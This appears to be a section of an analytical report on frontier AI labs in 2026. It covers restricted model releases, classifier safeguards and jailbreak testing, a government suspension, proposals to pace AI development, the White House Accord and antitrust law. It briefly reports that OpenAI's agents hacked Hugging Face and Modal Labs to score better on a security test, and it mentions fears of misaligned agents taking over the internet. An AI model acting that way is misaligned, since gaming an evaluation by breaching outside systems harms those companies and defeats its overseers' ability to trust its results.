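On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also said that no developer that Anthropic knew of, including Anthropic itself, had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had said in late May that it hoped to release such a model within weeks, so the decision was less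 sudden than these two statements suggest.

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious, so they also catch harmless requests, but it reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to Glasswing partners, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

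Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It saved time by making the product less useful, rather than less safe as in models of racing. It could block most biology questions immediately, while training a classifier to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones would have taken longer. This kind of haste hurts customers, and biologists who find the model useless can switch to a rival, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to narrow the safeguards later.

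Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. Google, by contrast, moved some of its Trust and Safety staff to other work after ChatGPT appeared.

### The order to suspend Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented.

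The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially stop new releases.

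Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government has not published the order. That makes it hard to judge whether officials had better evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

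No customer boycott in the cases examined so far removed a product from the market, let alone within hours. Whether the threat of such an order makes labs more careful depends on which labs receive one. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order mainly raised τ in the reputation condition, the chance that a lab loses its business however careful it is. It would raise *q* only if careless labs were more likely to receive such orders.

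### The restrictions on Sol

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also faced government restrictions. OpenAI released it on 26 June to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) puts the number at about 20 and reports that the government approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limit to a government request and objects to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. OpenAI rated Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on one security benchmark, while *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes it as comparable to Mythos 5.

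Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and the public got Sol on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

A shortage of computing power probably contributed to the decision. Draft web pages about the model leaked in March, before the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft described it as expensive to run and not ready for general release, and The Decoder quotes a plan to make it "much more efficient before any general release". In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee (2026) notes that Anthropic said it had restricted the model purely for safety. The drafts make it hard to believe that safety was the only reason. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens after partners had used their credits, compared with $10 for Fable 5. Even at the lower price,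 Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity.

A shortage of capacity does not explain why Anthropic chose software defenders as its customers for Mythos Preview, because it could have rationed the model by charging a high price to anyone willing to pay. In June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price and built both on the same underlying model, but released only the version with stronger safeguards to the public. Running costs do not explain that difference, so it is the best evidence that safety was a real reason.

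The evidence that Anthropic waited because it was ahead is more circumstantial. Anthropic must have expected to lose fairly little by waiting, since it thought 6 to 12 months would pass before many rivals had similar models, and it was still selling its strong Opus models. But in its announcement, it did not cite its written promise to delay when it has a significant lead. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on AISI's test after 16 days, and Anthropic waited another 47 days. Either Anthropic thought its lead was larger than that test suggested, or it was willing to wait without much of a lead.

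Anthropic also had reason to fear the reaction to a disaster. Many of the potential victims were its own business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their cloud services and also run some of the software that attackers would most like to break into. The government had already shown in February that it would punish Anthropic, although for being too strict. The June order confirms that a fear of official punishment would have been reasonable, but it can't explain Anthropic's decision, which was made in April.

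Some people suspected that the restriction was a publicity stunt. InfoQ (2026) describes commenters who compared Mythos to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced but at first withheld over safety concerns. Anthropic did get a lot of attention, and Fortune (2026) notes that Fable 5 came out just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. But AISI's results show that Anthropic did not make up the model's abilities, and Simon Willison, a developer who does not work for the company, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Publicity may have made the decision easier, but a lab that wanted only attention could have announced the dangers and sold the model anyway.

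### Whether a lead bought time, and whether caution spread

| Restriction | Who decided | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only selected organisations could use Mythos-class models | Anthropic | 7 April to 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 | Anthropic, to comply with a Commerce Department order | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Only approved partners could use Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

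Anthropic may not have freely chosen to restrict Mythos for the full nine weeks. Claw Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed giving more organisations access, partly because extra demand might interfere with the government's own use. But no source suggests that officials asked for the original restriction.

The restricted release gave Anthropic time to build safeguards, but defenders could not fix most of the flaws the model had found in that time. Early access helps most when an organisation has enough engineers to use it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said within two weeks that it had patched 271 flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. But the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that by September, software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos had discovered.

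If safeguards take nine weeks and a lead lasts four, a lab has to either release without them or spend five weeks behind. About two models in the top tenth for capability would come out during a nine-week wait, at the rate Zhang and colleagues counted. Frequent changes of lead therefore increase the competitive disadvantage of waiting for safeguards. Anthropic showed that a lab can keep waiting for nearly seven weeks after a rival has come close. We don't know what it would have done if a rival had clearly overtaken it, because Sol appeared 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.

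There is little evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic's decision to withhold a flagship model. It released GPT-5.5 to everyone while Mythos was still restricted, and limited Sol only because the government asked. When it held back parts of its work on Astra in August, it did not cite Anthropic's example. Anthropic's caution may instead have influenced OpenAI through the government. Anthropic says it worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. The government asked OpenAI to limit Sol that same month. But the restriction lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI disliked it.

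The two labs did converge on one lasting practice: releasing a model with safeguards to the public and a more permissive version to vetted users. OpenAI's programme came first, so Anthropic may have copied it. Anthropic expanded its programme to three levels of access in October, four months after Fable 5's release. This practice is easier to sustain in a close race than a long delay, because the lab can sell the public version as soon as its safeguards are ready and also earn money from the restricted one.

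## The 2026 proposals to slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026, but only for weeks at a time and without knowing whether the other would wait. During the same months, people at both companies asked for limits that would apply to every frontier lab. These requests are evidence of competitive pressure, because a lab that lost nothing by slowing down would have less need to restrict its rivals. But a lab might also want to restrict them because their accidents would hurt it, or because the limits would suit its business.

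Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose two labs each earn 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a lab that slows down alone earns 1. If a lab that races alone earns 4, it will race even when it trusts its rival to slow down, so the labs need a rule with penalties. If racing alone earns only 2.5, a lab will slow down when it trusts its rival to do the same, so inspectors who can confirm what each lab is doing may be enough. The 2026 proposals include both penalties and inspectors.

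### Whom each proposal would bind

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score on a security test. The first 1,134 signatures all came from employees of leading labs, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

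The signers of the frontier lab employee open letter asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down but did not commit any lab to using it. OpenAI endorsed the letter but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future", according to the statement in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

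By 12 September, Amodei thought the time had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
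2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators bound anyone, and it did not limit the company's speed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its provisions. Labs would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block releases and training. Evaluators would work inside every lab. Each lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and Amodei suggests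 60 to 90 days. A lab that reached a capability threshold could not train or deploy a stronger model until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

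Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs could easily game this measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab's models could become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

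| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What would trigger a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | No one | Nothing specified |
| Amodei's call, September | Anthropic now, other labs if they or governments agree | Progress that outruns safeguards |
| Amodei's outline for a law, November | All American companies at or near the frontier | A much more capable model, or one whose safeguards have not kept up |
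| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | Labs that agree to them | AI exceeding human ability by an agreed amount |

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted its own 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race. That is plausible, but a lab without investors might also choose a shorter wait when acting alone, because it alone would be held back while its rivals continued to add to the risk. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment that Anthropic might extend.

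During the wait, Anthropic can still sell the new model and use it for safety research, and it can continue capability research with the old one. The wait therefore causes little delay unless the new model is much better at research. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by a little over two days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back by 10 to 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by 7 days and the longer one by 30 to 45. The rule slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is when Amodei wants a limit.

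Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if Anthropic stopped all capability research during each wait, the total delay would be only 84 days.

Anthropic's other measures were probably a bigger sacrifice. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Parekh adds that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A leading lab can therefore choose to delay substantially despite competition, even if it would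 prefer a longer delay that also applied to its rivals.

Amodei argues that competition for staff can reward such choices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is only Amodei's account, but it is believable because researchers can see far more of a lab's safety work than customers can. Some researchers also leave. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and said of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

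Amodei admits that the leading company has more of this influence, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A lab that believes its example matters most when it leads has another reason to try to stay ahead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

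1. Internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, though it notes that laws might later make the four layers compulsory. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns against relying on voluntary commitments permanently, since no one can enforce them.

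In Gan's three-lab model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by arriving early. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. The table shows what happens if every lab has to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

| Computing power for safety | Capability research by racing labs | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on research |
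|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs offset some of the benefit by racing faster. With extra safety work, another month's delay removes less danger, so they accept less delay. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25 percent gain would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

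In the bottom row of the table, racing labs have no computing power left for customers. Real labs would be unlikely to go that far because they need the revenue, which Gan's model leaves out. The labs in Gan's model also cannot respond to one another's pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and outside evaluators can help sustain a slower pace. The Accord's auditors could do this only if rivals learned of their findings, which the companies did not have to publish.

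In Gan's model, full openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule does. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. But in practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

### Whether leading labs want to freeze the race

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to the September essay for a different reason. Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself, and points out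 that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

A limit's design determines whether it would freeze the labs' ranking. If a waiting period delays every lab equally, a lab that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. Under a capability threshold, the leader has to stop until it can show adequate safeguards, which gives rivals time to catch up. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of limit, and Altman and Brockman's limits work like thresholds, so neither plan simply protects the leader.

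Amodei's rivals also supported his call in September. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, though they had good reason to resist a rule that locked in Anthropic's lead. But all four run established labs and could share an interest in keeping out new competitors. Amodei's law would exempt small companies until they approached the frontier. A newcomer would then face the same tests and delays as the leaders, probably with less revenue to pay for them. Jensen Huang disagreed, but his company, Nvidia, sells chips and profits from a fast race.

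Critics also doubt the labs' sincerity because the labs have fought some of the rules that would restrain them. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they say in public. His example, according to Axios, was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI may object mainly to enforcement, since it later promised outside audits in the Accord, which has no penalties, though a lab might also reasonably support audits and oppose a badly written bill.

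PPC Land reports that a draft of the June executive order on AI gave the government 90 days to review new models. The final version allows 30 days, after opposition that reportedly came from Sacks as well as industry.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a different objection, that America cannot pause because China will not. Amodei puts America's lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If labs produce three generations of models a year, and each doubles the speed of research, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would set American labs back 90 to 135 days a year. A six-month lead would then last between 16 months and two years if Chinese labs moved as fast as American labs would have without the wait. If each generation sped up research by 20 percent instead, the lead would last four to six years. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a waiting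 period.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

Labs that agree to wait for one another could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat price-fixing and similar deals as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. A joint pause might look like an agreement to restrict output, one of the practices the act was meant to prevent.

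Courts might find a pause illegal even under the rule of reason, since the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety argument for banning competitive bidding. Labs would probably have to show that a pause benefits competition, for example by helping them offer better products, and not just that it prevents a disaster.

A lab can generally choose to wait on its own. Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to distinguish acting alone from acting by agreement. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but assisting the other project would probably require an agreement. Similarly, Anthropic's 14-day wait is its own decision, but it would take a much greater legal risk if it promised OpenAI that it would wait as long as OpenAI did too.

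American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Labs therefore have a legal reason to ask the federal government for limits instead of negotiating them privately, so their appeals do not show that they would be unable to trust one another.

Felstead suggests several ways to make cooperation safer:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It already applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could allow temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk and are open to review.
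- Congress could create an exemption like the one in a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. This would help labs warn one another, but it would not clearly cover a joint pause.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they act on it.

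Under a broad exemption, three labs could agree to delay cheaper models and keep charging more for their old ones, and customers would find it hard to tell this from caution. Felstead therefore wants an exemption for output limits to apply only when there is a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, although the companies did not agree to limit their speed.

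### Laws as another cause of better safety practices

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some safety practices compulsory for large frontier developers. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Google's three-week delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would probably break this law today. A lab that now publishes its report on time may be doing so only because the law requires it.

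The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Labs can show that they comply by following its code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework. They send the framework to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

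New York's RAISE Act also requires labs to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it does not take effect until January 2027. It can explain earlier improvements only if labs were preparing for it.

These laws make it hard to attribute the improvements since 2025 to competition, but they cannot explain everything companies have done on safety. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023 and 11 other companies adopted similar ones, mostly before such laws existed. Meta and xAI face the same California law, yet Meta's score in the AI Safety Index rose in 2026 while xAI's fell sharply. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos or to wait 14 days before using a new model for research. Competition, the staff's convictions and fear of stricter laws are more likely explanations for those decisions.

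The laws also leave labs considerable freedom over how much safety to promise. Cofone observes in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) that AI providers increasingly write the standards for judging their own systems. Under SB 53, a lab that runs 15 of the 20 tests it promised may break the law, while a lab that promises 10 and runs them all complies. That could encourage labs to promise less. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough.

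A researcher could separate the effects of law and competition more clearly by comparing practices that became compulsory with those that stayed voluntary. If labs published more reports after January 2026 but didn't spend more time testing their models, the law would be the more likely cause. If voluntary testing also improved, especially at labs whose customers had begun asking about it, competition would be part of the cause. Even then, the law might have helped, because customers can compare labs' safety practices more easily when every lab has to publish them.
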